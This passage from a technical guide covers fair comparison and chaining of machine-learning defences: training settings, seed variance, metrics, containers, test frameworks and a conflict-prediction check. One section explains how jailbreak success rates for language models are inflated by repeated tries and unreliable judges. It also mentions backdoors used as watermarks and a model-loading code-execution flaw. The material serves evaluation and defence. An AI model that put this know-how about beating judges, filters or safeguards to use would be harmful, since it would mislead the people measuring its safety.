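Pang and colleagues compared the training settings in 21 papers on adversarial training. Training lasted between 30 and 300 passes through the data, the number of images per step ranged from 32 to 256, and the papers used three different values of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. When they changed only the weight decay, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training against AutoAttack rose from 46.4% to 52.2%. Accuracy on clean images was about 86% in both cases, so checking only that figure would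 not have revealed the difference.

Their results also allow a direct comparison of plain adversarial training and TRADES with the same network, pixel limit and attack:

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES leads in both rows, by 2.2 and 1.6 points. But TRADES originally used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain training. If each method uses its original value, plain training leads by 1.3 points. Early stopping was therefore probably not the only reason plain training caught up with TRADES in 2020. Pang and colleagues also attribute part of that result to well-chosen settings.

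Training both defences with the same recipe can also be unfair. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes training on CIFAR-10 with 20 million extra images from an image generator. The best model appeared at around pass 86 of 400 without the extra images, and at the end with them. Short training with the extra images left the model less robust than it could have been, so stopping both defences at pass 86 would handicap the one that uses generated data.

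Testers can compare two defences more fairly by giving each the same amount of tuning, on images kept apart from the test set, and publishing the settings chosen for each. If there is no budget for tuning, a shared recipe is acceptable as long as the tester states whose it was, because the developers of one of the defences will often have picked settings that suit their own method.

### The dataset and the model

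A larger network is usually more robust when trained the same way. Pang and colleagues tested plain adversarial training against AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 48.5% with ResNet-18 and 52.2% with a much larger network. This 3.7-point difference is bigger than many improvements papers report for new methods.

A method may help one network and not another, so subtracting a few points doesn't correct for network size. When Pang and colleagues replaced the activation function with a smoother one, robust accuracy against PGD rose by 0.7 points with ResNet-18 but fell by 0.2 points with a larger network.

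Datasets can change the size of an effect much more. Waheed and colleagues applied adversarial training with a limit of 0.06 to census records and to photographs of faces. Robust accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the census records and from 17% to 33% on the faces, where they doubt that the resulting model should be called robust. A limit of 0.06 does not mean the same thing for a table of records as for a photograph, so these results don't show that faces are harder to protect in general. They do show that it is risky to assume a ranking of defences on one kind of data will hold on another.

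The tester should run both defences on the same training and test split and on the same network. It is worth testing on a second dataset too, preferably one similar to the practitioner's own. The tester should report the results for each dataset separately, since an average can hide a change in which defence does better.

### The metric

Some researchers report the share of images for which an attack can fool the model with a change within a fixed limit. Others report the median change needed to fool the model. Converting one metric into the other requires the results for individual images, so without them, two papers that use different metrics are not comparable even if everything else matches.

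Results at a single fixed limit also can't show whether one defence does better against small changes and the other against large ones. Plotting robust accuracy at several sizes of change makes this visible. The area under the curve is a convenient summary, but Cinà and colleagues warn that it depends on the model's accuracy on clean images, so it can't be compared fairly between models whose clean accuracy differs.

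"Attack success rate" can be defined in two ways. Pang and colleagues' large network classified 86% of clean images correctly and 52% of perturbed ones. The attack success rate is 48% if every wrong answer after the attack counts as a success, but about 39% if the rate is calculated only over images the network classified correctly before the attack. Both definitions are valid, but a reader comparing figures from two papers that define the rate differently could see a nine-point improvement where there is none.

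### The number of runs

Training starts from random weights and takes the training examples in random order. A number called the seed controls both, and changing it changes the score. The effect can be large when an attack barely works. With only six poisoned sentences and no defence, the backdoor of Waheed and colleagues had an average success rate of 19.2% over five runs, but individual runs ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%. A tester who ran the undefended model once and got 33.9%, then ran a useless defence once and got 2.1%, would wrongly credit the defence with the drop.

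Robust accuracy usually varies less, though still enough to matter. Suppose defence A has an average of 48% and defence B of 50%, each with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between seeds (the numbers are invented). With n seeds for each defence, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.2²/n + 1.2²/n)

For three seeds this comes to 0.98 points. To get a 95% interval, the tester multiplies it by a factor from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few runs. For two groups of three runs, the factor is 2.78.

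| Seeds per defence | Standard error | Factor | 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 2.78 | −0.7 to 4.7 points |
| 4 | 0.85 | 2.45 | −0.1 to 4.1 points |
| 5 | 0.76 | 2.31 | 0.25 to 3.75 points |

With three seeds, A could still be slightly better than B. With five, the data favour B, but its lead could be anywhere from a quarter of a point to nearly four points. Rerunning each defence and checking only that its result fell within the 3% tolerance for reproduction could not have shown which was better.

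The tester should choose the number of seeds beforehand, because adding runs until the interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely. Comparing many combinations of defences has the same effect.

This interval covers only the variation between training runs, and the choice of test images adds more. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 give a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. Because strong attacks are slow, a tester may use only 1,000 images, which widens the margin to about three points. Testing both defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that are hard for one defence are often hard for the other.

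### Language models

All of this assumes that success is easy to recognise, as it is for an image classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that adversarial machine-learning problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate for large language models (LLMs).

A typical attack on a language model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce content its developer has forbidden. There is no agreed limit on the input comparable to 8/255, so testers of two defences may have allowed quite different attackers. Automated searches work poorly on text, and in the studies Rando and colleagues cite, people still outperformed them, so the strength of a test depends on who carried it out. Many leading models are also available only as online services that their developers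 update without notice, so two defences tested a month apart may have been tested on different models.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field has moved from artificial problems to real ones, and that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little progress against the worst attacks and think weak evaluations make any progress hard to confirm. They suggest studying narrower, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding. That would also make two defences easier to compare, though a practitioner would then have to judge how closely the narrow problem resembles the real one.

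In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately. Their examples mostly compare attacks or models, but the same conditions apply to comparisons of defences.

The first condition often fails because of the number of tries. In one published comparison, a jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older method 31%. The new method got 392 tries at each forbidden request and the old one got a single try. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

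1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, at least one of 392 tries succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older Llama model forbidden requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge of success. Two defences should therefore be compared using the same number of tries, and a low success rate after one try is weak evidence of how a defence will hold up against an attacker who can keep asking.

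A test can be inaccurate because of the requests it uses. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in that earlier study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answers such questions isn't necessarily unsafe, and a defence that blocks them may just be refusing too much. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, so a test also has to measure how well the defended model handles ordinary requests.

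The other source of error is the judge, usually another language model that decides whether each answer counts as harmful. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first system, but recognises 90% and miscounts 30% on the second.

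A defence can cause such a difference by changing how the model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often misclassified one model's particular style of safe answer as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A defence may also contain a filter that resembles the judge. It will then block just the answers the judge would have counted as harmful, as Rando and colleagues point out, and get a near-perfect score without stopping the harmful answers that both the filter and the judge miss.

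Using the same judge for both defences is therefore not enough. The tester also needs people to label a sample of answers from each defended model, according to a written definition of harm, and can then estimate the judge's TPR and FPR for each defence separately. Rearranging the formula gives a corrected rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems in the example, this is (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), which is 50% in both cases.

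## Connecting defences to a pipeline and choosing a test framework

Two defences that a tester has reproduced and compared fairly may still fail to run one after the other. Each is usually a research program with its own file formats and software. To connect one to a pipeline, the tester must find out what it takes in, what it returns and how much of its code has to change. Test frameworks do part of this work, but which part varies widely between them.

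### What each stage accepts and returns

Sharma and colleagues define the four stages by their inputs and outputs.

| Stage | Accepts | Returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Dataset | Dataset | Outlier removal |
| In-training | Dataset and model architecture | Trained model | Adversarial training |
| Post-training | Trained model and dataset | Modified model | Pruning |
| Deployment | Model and inputs | Filtered inputs or outputs | A filter that blocks malicious queries |

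The architecture is the layout of the network before training has set its weights.

These interfaces also determine which defences can share a stage. A pre-training defence returns the same kind of thing it accepts, so a tester can run a watermarking step and then an outlier filter. The same goes for two post-training defences. In-training defences accept an architecture but return a trained model, so two of them can't simply be run in sequence. If adversarial training runs first and DP-SGD then starts from the bare architecture, the robust weights are lost. If DP-SGD starts from the robust weights instead, its guarantee doesn't cover the earlier training, which used the same records without any noise. Getting both protections requires a single training procedure that provides them, which is a new method and needs its own tests.

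In practice, deployment-stage defences do not always return a filtered input or output. Fingerprinting returns a confidence score, and an explanation method returns the importance of each feature. This causes no trouble at the end of a pipeline, where no later step uses the result.

### A wrapper for the outlier detector

To connect the outlier detector's list of ones (for outliers) and zeros to the training step, Sharma and colleagues added a wrapper that filters the data and saves the result as NumPy arrays, a common file format for numerical data in Python. Such a wrapper has to

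- load the images, their labels and the detector's flags;
- find the positions where the flag is 0;
- keep the images and the labels at those positions;
- save both in the format that the training step reads.

With the Purdue settings, about 45,000 of the 50,000 training images remain.

Connecting a defence to a pipeline takes only a few lines of code, but some mistakes produce no error message. For example, the list of flags is the same length as the list of labels, and its values, 0 and 1, are also valid CIFAR-10 labels (aeroplane and automobile). If someone saves the flags in place of the labels, training runs normally and the model learns to separate ordinary images from odd ones, though its very low accuracy would at least reveal the mistake.

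A wrapper that deletes the wrong 5,000 images is harder to catch, because a network trained on 45,000 randomly chosen images will score nearly as well on clean test images as one trained on the correctly filtered set. A better and more direct test is to add a few conspicuous records to the training data, confirm that the detector flags them, and then check that they are missing from the saved file.

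Later steps may also rely on dataset properties that the wrapper has changed. The ε of DP-SGD depends on the share of the dataset in each training batch. If the wrapper reduces the dataset from 50,000 images to 45,000, a batch of 128 goes from 0.26% of the dataset to 0.28%. If the privacy calculation still takes the old size from a configuration file, it will give an ε that is slightly too low, making the guarantee look stronger than it is.

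### Six requirements and the barriers to them

Sharma and colleagues set six requirements for adding a defence to a pipeline. For each, they describe the obstacles they met and give advice to researchers who publish defences.

| Requirement | Meaning | Obstacles | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The source code is public, from the authors or a third party | About 30% of papers had no public artifact | Release an official artifact |
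| Reproducible | The original code and data give the reported results | Bugs, mismatched software, missing settings | Supply validated code with clear instructions |
| Replicable | Results are consistent with other data or modified code | Little guidance on using the defence in a whole pipeline | Include a minimal example pipeline |
| Self-contained | The defence runs in an isolated environment | The effort needed varied | Supply a ready-made container |
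| Extensible | It works with other datasets of the same type and other architectures | Code written around one architecture | Avoid ties to a particular model |
| Modular | It fits into a stage, with described inputs and outputs | Dependence on choices at another stage | Separate the stages and document what still links them |

Only some of the requirements depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can reproduce an unavailable artifact, but a defence can be replicable without being reproducible. Self-containment matters because the Purdue framework runs each defence in isolation. A defence that can't run that way counts as not composable, even if it is fully extensible. A team whose own software matches the defence's could ignore the self-containment requirement.

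The hardest barrier is a defence that restricts choices at another stage. Sharma and colleagues give the example of adversarial contrastive pre-training, a method from 2020. Its name suggests the pre-training stage, but it produces a partly trained model that needs a particular kind of further training. That can determine the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the loss function and the schedule for the size of the training steps. A tester who adopts it can't freely choose DP-SGD for the in-training stage. A wrapper doesn't help, because the incompatibility isn't caused by file formats. The tester can still treat the two stages as one block, but that leaves no place for another in-training defence.

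Two of the methods the team did bring in had milder versions of this problem. One was BadNets, a 2017 method for planting backdoors, which the team used for watermarking because a backdoor known only to the owner can serve as proof of ownership. Its code mixed marking the images with training the model, so the team changed it to produce the marked dataset beforehand. The other was a fairness method that turns photographs into sketches before training. The team ran the sketching as a subprocess.

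The remaining barriers are more mundane. Some programs use their own file formats or change the set of labels, some need old graphics hardware or obsolete libraries, and some come without the seeds or settings used to produce the published result.

### The container contract

A container packages a program with the versions of the software it needs and runs it apart from everything else on the machine. The Purdue team built one for each defence, because the defences needed different versions of Python, CUDA and machine-learning libraries. Every container has the same three folders:

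- /data holds the outputs of all earlier steps;
- /config holds the model architecture and the dataset's parameters;
- /output is where the defence writes its results.

In the four-stage example, the outlier detector reads the CIFAR-10 images from /data, and its wrapper writes the filtered set to /output. The framework makes this set available in the /data folder of the adversarial-training container, which writes a trained model to its own /output. Pruning needs both a model and images, and both are in its /data folder because that folder holds the results of every earlier step. The containers can use different versions of Python. This arrangement works with Docker and with Apptainer, an alternative for computing clusters that restrict what users may run.

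The contract specifies where the files are, but a tester still has to check what the numbers in them mean. Image data often causes problems. Sharma and colleagues, for example, normalise CIFAR-10 before training by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attack container expects ordinary pixels and applies the usual limit of 8/255 to normalised ones, it can change each original pixel by only about 2/255. The attack runs without an error, but the defence looks far more robust than it is.

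A container also doesn't include the graphics card or its driver. A defence that depends on CUDA 9 may therefore fail on a new machine even if the container has all the original libraries.

### When a port changes the defence

According to the notes on the pruning and fingerprinting methods, the team put them in containers with minimal effort. Other defences needed real changes. The team moved one in-training method from Python 2 to Python 3 and rewrote a watermarking method to use PyTorch instead of Keras, another machine-learning library.

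Rewriting a method for another library is riskier than updating its syntax, because libraries have different default settings. Keras and PyTorch, for instance, set a network's starting weights differently unless the programmer specifies them.

Moving a step can also matter even when its code stays the same. The Purdue watermark is a five-by-five-pixel pattern, and the team's baseline training randomly crops and flips the images. A pattern placed in the corner before these steps will sometimes end up in the opposite corner or lose a few pixels, while one added afterwards always stays where it is. The order could affect how well the model memorises the watermark, or how easily another defence removes it.

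The main check is the double baseline from the reproduction record. If a defence matches its target figures outside the framework but not inside it, the likely cause is the wrapper or a format conversion. This check covers only the figures compared.

DP-SGD is a case where that may not be enough. The method has to separate each record's influence from that of the others in order to clip it. Batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNet, rescales each image using averages over the whole batch, so each record also affects how the network processes the others. The main text of the Purdue study describes keeping these layers but turning off their stored averages, whereas the appendix describes a network without them. If the layers stayed in, clipping would not limit a record's full influence, and the stated ε might not hold. Accuracy would look normal either way, so anyone porting DP-SGD should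 inspect these layers directly, and can replace them with group normalisation, which handles each image separately.

For steps that involve no randomness, such as filtering or converting files, the tester can run the original and the ported version on the same hundred images and check that every output value matches apart from rounding. Training is random, so for an in-training defence the tester has to compare averages over several seeds.

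### AMULET and the survey of libraries

A shared library avoids most of these conversions by rewriting every defence for the same interface and software. Waheed and colleagues evaluated 11 such libraries on four criteria before building AMULET.

| Criterion | Meaning | Result for the 11 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Covers attacks, defences and metrics for different risks | Seven partly, none fully |
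| Consistent | Has an easy-to-use, uniform interface | All except DPMLBench, a benchmark for private training |
| Extensible | Users can easily add modules | Five fully, one partly |
| Applicable | Can test how a defence affects risks it was not designed for | None |

The survey is useful, but its four criteria are AMULET's design goals, so unsurprisingly only AMULET meets them all. The test for extensibility is also indirect, since a library passes if it has a detailed contributor guide with coding standards and fails if it has no guide. A well-organised library without a guide might be easier to extend than a messy one with a good guide.

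The last row matters most for testing combinations. In principle, a tester could train a model with a defence from one library and attack it using another library. But the libraries are designed differently, so the tester would have to write code to connect them and check that this code doesn't change the results.

AMULET groups its modules by risk, with attacks, defences and metrics under each. Most attacks and defences take a PyTorch model and some settings, and the matching metrics take their output. All defences against the same risk must provide the same command, such as "train_robust" for poisoning or "train_private" for membership inference. An automatic conformance test rejects any new version of the library in which a defence lacks its command, but it does not guarantee that the defence works.

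Waheed and colleagues tested extensibility by adding text to a library built for images and tables. They needed three kinds of module:

- a dataset class for text that has been split into tokens, the units a language model reads;
- a wrapper that turns a large language model into a classifier;
- an attack and a defence for text, namely a backdoor attack and the ONION filter.

No existing module had to change. The library's version of DP-SGD, which had previously run only on images and tables, worked on a model with three billion parameters. This is good evidence for the design, but the language model was only sorting sentences into two classes, so the existing metrics could still count right and wrong answers. Evaluating a chatbot's free-form answers would require new metrics and a judge, with the difficulties that Chouldechova and colleagues describe.

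AMULET covers many risks, but few of them in depth. The only evasion attack it lists is PGD, and testing against PGD alone can overstate robust accuracy by several percentage points. It lists no defence against attribute inference or against distribution inference, which estimates overall properties of the training data. It also can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD.

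### Library or containers

A shared library makes the settings visible, so a tester can give two defences the same optimiser, weight decay and number of training passes. However, someone has to rewrite each defence for the library, and the rewritten version may behave differently from the original, as the APGD attack did in AttackBench.

Containers preserve each defence's original code, so this problem is much smaller, but they also preserve its original settings, which are easy to overlook. Sharma and colleagues deliberately kept each paper's own optimiser and schedule, and if a difference in optimisers lowers accuracy or protection, they count the loss as a conflict between the defences. That is reasonable for a practitioner who plans to run the published code unchanged, but less helpful for finding out why two defences conflict. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, changing weight decay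 alone moved robust accuracy by more than the Purdue threshold for a severe change, although weight decay has nothing to do with the idea behind a defence. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the need to vary these settings systematically and leave it to future work.

A tester who uses containers can reduce the problem by listing each program's optimiser, schedule and image preparation in the reproduction record. If two defences then appear to conflict, the tester can rerun them with matching settings before concluding that the defences themselves are the cause.

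### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the library in the APGD comparison, began at IBM and now belongs to a branch of the Linux Foundation. The OECD's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, lists four kinds of threat that the library covers: evasion, poisoning, extraction (model theft) and inference (data leakage). ART works with all the popular machine-learning libraries and with images, tables, audio and video. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (2026) counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences.

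IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* describes several types of defence in ART, including pre-processing inputs, adding adversarial examples to the training data, and detecting altered inputs while the model is in use. A pre-processing step that cleans each input just before the model sees it belongs to the deployment stage, though its name could suggest pre-training.

ART saves testers a lot of work because they don't have to write the attacks themselves, but they still have to decide the order of the defences, pass files between stages and work out which defence caused a change.

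ART was still in use in 2026, but new versions had become rare. Cankurt dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed it as the newest in June 2026. Developers were still working on the project after that release, since Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* records a code change on 12 December 2025.

ART versions up to 1.20.1 also have a known security flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, it affects the component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines. When the component loads a model file, it can execute any code hidden inside. An attacker who can put a file in the pipeline's storage, or make the pipeline load a different file, can run programs on the testing machine. People who use only ART's attacks and defences don't need this component. But the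 same danger exists wherever one step loads a model that another step has saved, so testers should use formats or loading options that accept only numbers.

### Dioptra

Dioptra is a test platform from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development began in 2022 and that the software was in a preliminary state until 26 July 2024 (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*). By May 2026 it had reached version 1.1.0, and NIST's *Dioptra* describes development as ongoing.

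*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. A tester adds a defence as a plugin and lists the experiment's steps in a text file. The platform keeps snapshots of everything the experiment used and a full history of its inputs, so another person can repeat it.

Plugins also declare the types of their inputs and outputs, which helps to catch connections that cannot work. More specific types catch more of these mistakes. If the type is only "list of whole numbers", the outlier detector's flags would pass as labels. A tester can prevent this by defining separate types for flags and labels.

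Dioptra also runs experiments in containers, but it supplies one per machine-learning library (PyTorch and TensorFlow), each in a version for graphics cards. Two defences that need different versions of PyTorch can't both use the standard container. NIST also lists access controls as still to come, so putting confidential models on an installation shared with other teams would be unwise.

Dioptra is best suited to organisations that need a record of who tested what. The tester still has to supply suitable defences, choose the combinations and interpret the results.

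### Armory

The US defence research agency DARPA paid for Armory through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA's *GARD* says a new testbed was needed because existing evaluations often used simplistic measures that may have little to do with security. DARPA (2021) announced Armory as a way to test defences against known attacks in relevant scenarios, and to change those scenarios to see whether the results hold.

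In the original version of Armory, one configuration file describes the whole test. According to Armory's documentation, a single command starts a container, runs the chosen scenario and then removes the container, leaving the results in a folder on the user's machine. The developers required each attack and defence to extend an existing ART class so that they would be interchangeable. The container gives a defence a fixed environment, but someone still has to adapt the defence's code to ART.

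This version will not be developed further. *armory-testbed*, its page in the Ecosyste.ms index of research software, reproduces a notice restricting the software to participants in GARD and dates the last change to 19 January 2024. The programme has since ended. Anyone who finds an older tutorial that begins by installing "armory-testbed" should look for its successor, armory-library.

The successor dropped the containers and is an ordinary Python library. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* describes a sequence of three tests: the model on normal data, the model under attack, and the attacked model with a defence added. This makes it easy to isolate the effect of one defence. But the library so far specialises in evasion attacks, and its built-in defences act just before or after the model's prediction, so it would not help test outlier removal against poisoning, for example.

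Its upkeep is also doubtful. As of October 2025, piwheels' *armory-library* listed the last release as 26 June 2024, although three developers had changed the code in the year before the index was last updated. The code requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART, so users can't simply switch to the attacks in a newer version.

### Experiment tracking and data versioning

Some teams may need only general-purpose tools. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records the settings and results of each run, so a tester can later look up which weight decay produced which robust accuracy. Dioptra comes with MLflow, and armory-library sends its settings and results to MLflow.

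A tracker stores only what a program sends to it. If a container has a hard-coded learning rate and never sends it to the tracker, the rate will be missing from the record.

Data versioning does a similar job for datasets. A tool such as DVC computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of a file, and the code changes if even one image changes. In the outlier example, the original 50,000 images and the remaining 45,000 might both be called "CIFAR-10" in a results table, but their hashes would differ. Hashes can identify trained models in the same way. Neither kind of tool checks whether one defence's output is suitable input for the next, so the tester has to add those checks.

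### Choosing a framework

| Framework | How a defence gets in | What it automates | What it leaves to the tester | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landseer (Purdue) | Authors' code in its own container | Interface checks, runs of many combinations, search for interactions | Matching of training settings, data other than images | Code available to reviewers, public release planned |
| AMULET | Rewritten as a PyTorch module | Tests of one defence against several risks | Pairs of in-training defences, stronger evasion attacks | In active development, according to its authors |
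| ART | Rewritten for ART's classes | A large set of attacks and defences | Order of defences, passing of files, analysis | Version 1.20.1 still the newest in June 2026 |
| Dioptra | Plugin | Running, snapshots and history of experiments | Supply of defences, choice of combinations, analysis | Version 1.1.0, development ongoing |
| armory-library | Built on ART | Clean, attacked and defended evaluation | Poisoning, defences before or during training | No release between June 2024 and October 2025 |

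The Purdue framework is the closest fit for chaining several published defences, but it is research code that few people outside the team have probably used. Its three-folder contract is simple enough to copy without the rest of the framework. A team with four defences could put each one in its own container and write a short script that runs the containers in order, attacks the result with ART and records everything in MLflow.

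AMULET makes more sense for a team that plans to deploy one defence and wants to know whether that defence makes another risk worse. Dioptra offers the most to a team that mainly needs an audit trail for many people's experiments. The team should record the exact version of whichever framework it picks.

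## Choosing and running tests of combined defences

Even a small set of defences can be combined in more ways than most teams have the resources to test. Testers have to choose which combinations to run, reuse work between them, and decide how much a score must change before the change counts as an interaction.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the tester may run any subset of a stage's defences, in any order. With one defence there are two options: run it or leave it out. Two defences, A and B, give five: neither, A alone, B alone, A then B, and B then A. Three defences give 16 options and four give 65. For n defences the number is

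the sum, for k from 0 to n, of n! / (n − k)!

where k is how many of them the tester runs.

The number of possible configurations is the product of the number of options at each stage. Two pre-training defences, one in-training, two post-training and one deployment defence give 5 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 100 configurations, including the one with no defence. The same six defences form only 15 pairs. Adding a second deployment defence raises the number of configurations to 250 but the number of pairs to only 21.

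| Defences in the configuration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations (of 100) | 1 | 6 | 17 | 28 | 28 | 16 | 4 |

The 15 pairs make 17 configurations because, in two of the pairs, both defences act at the same stage and can run in either order. Testing each defence alone and every pair covers 24 of the 100 configurations, but none with three or more defences. Most earlier studies stopped at pairs, according to Sharma and colleagues.

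Some configurations are impossible to run, and others aren't worth running. The appendix of the Landseer study lists settings for 11 techniques: two pre-training, four in-training, two post-training and three deployment. If testers could use any subset of these, in any order within each stage, there would be 5 × 65 × 5 × 16 = 26,000 configurations. In-training defences can't simply run one after another, and allowing at most one of them cuts the number to 2,000. Also allowing at most one deployment technique cuts it to 500. A count of combinations means little unless the tester states the rule behind it, and Sharma and colleagues don't explain which restrictions produce their total of more than 700.

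Some orders are redundant too. Fingerprinting and explanation methods both read the finished model without changing it, so testing them in one order is enough.

### Reusing shared steps

Many configurations share their first steps. In the four-stage example, a pipeline that ends with pruning and one that ends with fingerprinting may both start with the same outlier removal and adversarial training, and running those two steps twice would waste hours.

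Landseer's scheduler first checks that each defence supports the dataset and fits the neighbouring stages. It then generates all valid pipelines, splits them into tasks and merges these into one graph, in which a shared task appears only once. Every task has an identifier computed from the tool, its configuration and the contents of its input files. If a stored result has the same identifier, the scheduler skips the task and passes that result to the next one.

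Changing a setting automatically reruns only the tasks it affects. If the tester lowers the outlier remover's contamination rate from 0.1 to 0.05, the filtering task gets a new identifier. The filtered dataset changes, so every later task that uses it also gets a new identifier. Pipelines without outlier removal keep their stored results.

For the 100 configurations above, the saving looks like this:

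| Task | Runs without reuse | Runs with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training defences | 120 | 4 |
| Training, ordinary or defended | 100 | 10 |
| Post-training defences | 120 | 40 |
| Deployment defence | 50 | 50 |

There are five possible training sets and two ways to train on each, so the tester only has to train ten models to cover all 100 configurations. Training is usually the slowest step, especially adversarial training. Reusing trained models saves much less time on the attacks at the end, because the tester still has to attack each different model.

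Each machine in Landseer keeps recent results on its own disk and copies them to a store that all machines share. When a local disk fills up, the machine deletes the least recently used results from it. The shared store keeps the full history, so an interrupted experiment can resume.

A team that builds its own cache should include the random seed in the configuration, or a rerun with a new seed will return the old result. The identifier should also include a hash of the container. Otherwise, the team can fix a bug in a defence and still get the scores from before the fix.

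Reuse also has a statistical advantage when the tester compares a model before and after pruning. Both scores come from the same trained model, so luck in training can't explain the difference. But each trained model in the example serves ten configurations, so one unlucky training run can make all ten look bad. Ten weak scores from the same run therefore count as one piece of evidence, and the tester can get a second only by training again with another seed.

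### Def\Con, a check without experiments

Testers can predict some conflicts from what the defences do. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a check called Def\Con that testers can do on paper in a few minutes.

They identify two causes of conflict. First, an earlier defence may rely on a weakness that a later one removes. Many watermarks are backdoors, for example, so a method that removes backdoors may remove the watermark too. Second, a later defence may override the earlier one's changes, as when a second round of training erases what a model learned in the first.

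For two defences applied in a known order, the check goes as follows:

1. See whether they act at the same stage.
2. If they do, predict a conflict if the later one makes global changes, such as retraining the model or transforming every training record. Predict an alignment if it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing at all.
3. If they act at different stages, see whether the earlier one relies on a risk, such as a backdoor. If it doesn't, predict an alignment.
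4. If it does, predict a conflict if the later defence reduces that risk, even as a side effect. Otherwise predict an alignment.

Duddu and colleagues use only three stages and count deployment as part of post-training, so they put pruning and fingerprinting in the same stage, while Landseer separates them. Step 2 is also different in their appendix, where two defences conflict only if both make global changes. The version in the main text flags more pairs, so it is safer for deciding what to test.

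With more than two defences, the method checks them in pairs and rejects the whole combination if any pair conflicts.

#### How accurate the predictions were

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, which predicts that defences at different stages are compatible and defences at the same stage are not. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of alignments predicted correctly and the share of conflicts predicted correctly.

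| | 8 known pairs | 30 new pairs | 30 new pairs after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignments predicted correctly | 4 of 5 | 22 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Conflicts predicted correctly | 3 of 3 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Balanced accuracy of Def\Con | 90% | 81% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy of the stage rule | 40% | 36% | 37% |

The headline comparison for the new pairs is 86% against 36% for the stage rule, but the 36% dates from before the tuning. The 37% is recalculated from the same counts, and the difference between 36% and 37% is trivial. More importantly, the stage rule is a very weak baseline. Always answering "alignment" would get every alignment right and every conflict wrong, giving a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is higher than the stage rule's.

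The 90% does not come from an independent test either, because Duddu and colleagues developed Def\Con using the literature that supplied the eight pairs. With so few pairs, one judgement can also change the result substantially. They count one pair, a fairness method and a privacy method that both act before training, as a correct prediction because they consider both changes local. Elsewhere they give private and fair synthetic data as examples of global changes. The method uses the votes of an ensemble of models, so "local" may well be right, but labelling it "global" would lower the balanced accuracy to 80%.

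The 30 new pairs are better evidence. Duddu and colleagues tested them on small images of clothing (FMNIST) and faces (UTKFace), with five runs each, and counted a pair as conflicting if either defence did clearly worse than it did alone on either dataset. Def\Con classified 27 of the 30 pairs correctly.

They then looked for settings that would resolve the conflicts. The rise from 81% to 86% comes from a single pair, a watermark in the training data combined with one in the model's answers. After 18 experiments with different settings on the face pictures, they found one setting they counted as resolving the conflict. With it, the owner recovered 70% of the second watermark, compared with 78% when that watermark was used alone. Scores varied so much between runs that the eight-point drop could be chance or a real loss. Under Landseer's thresholds, a loss of that size would count as severe,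 so 81% is the safer figure to quote.

Recognising 5 of 7 conflicts gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 96% for the true rate. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent when many share a defence. In all five recognised conflicts, a watermark comes first and a method for removing backdoors comes later. The override rule in step 2 went untested because none of the new pairs had a later defence that made global changes at the same stage, and Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training.

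#### The conflicts it missed

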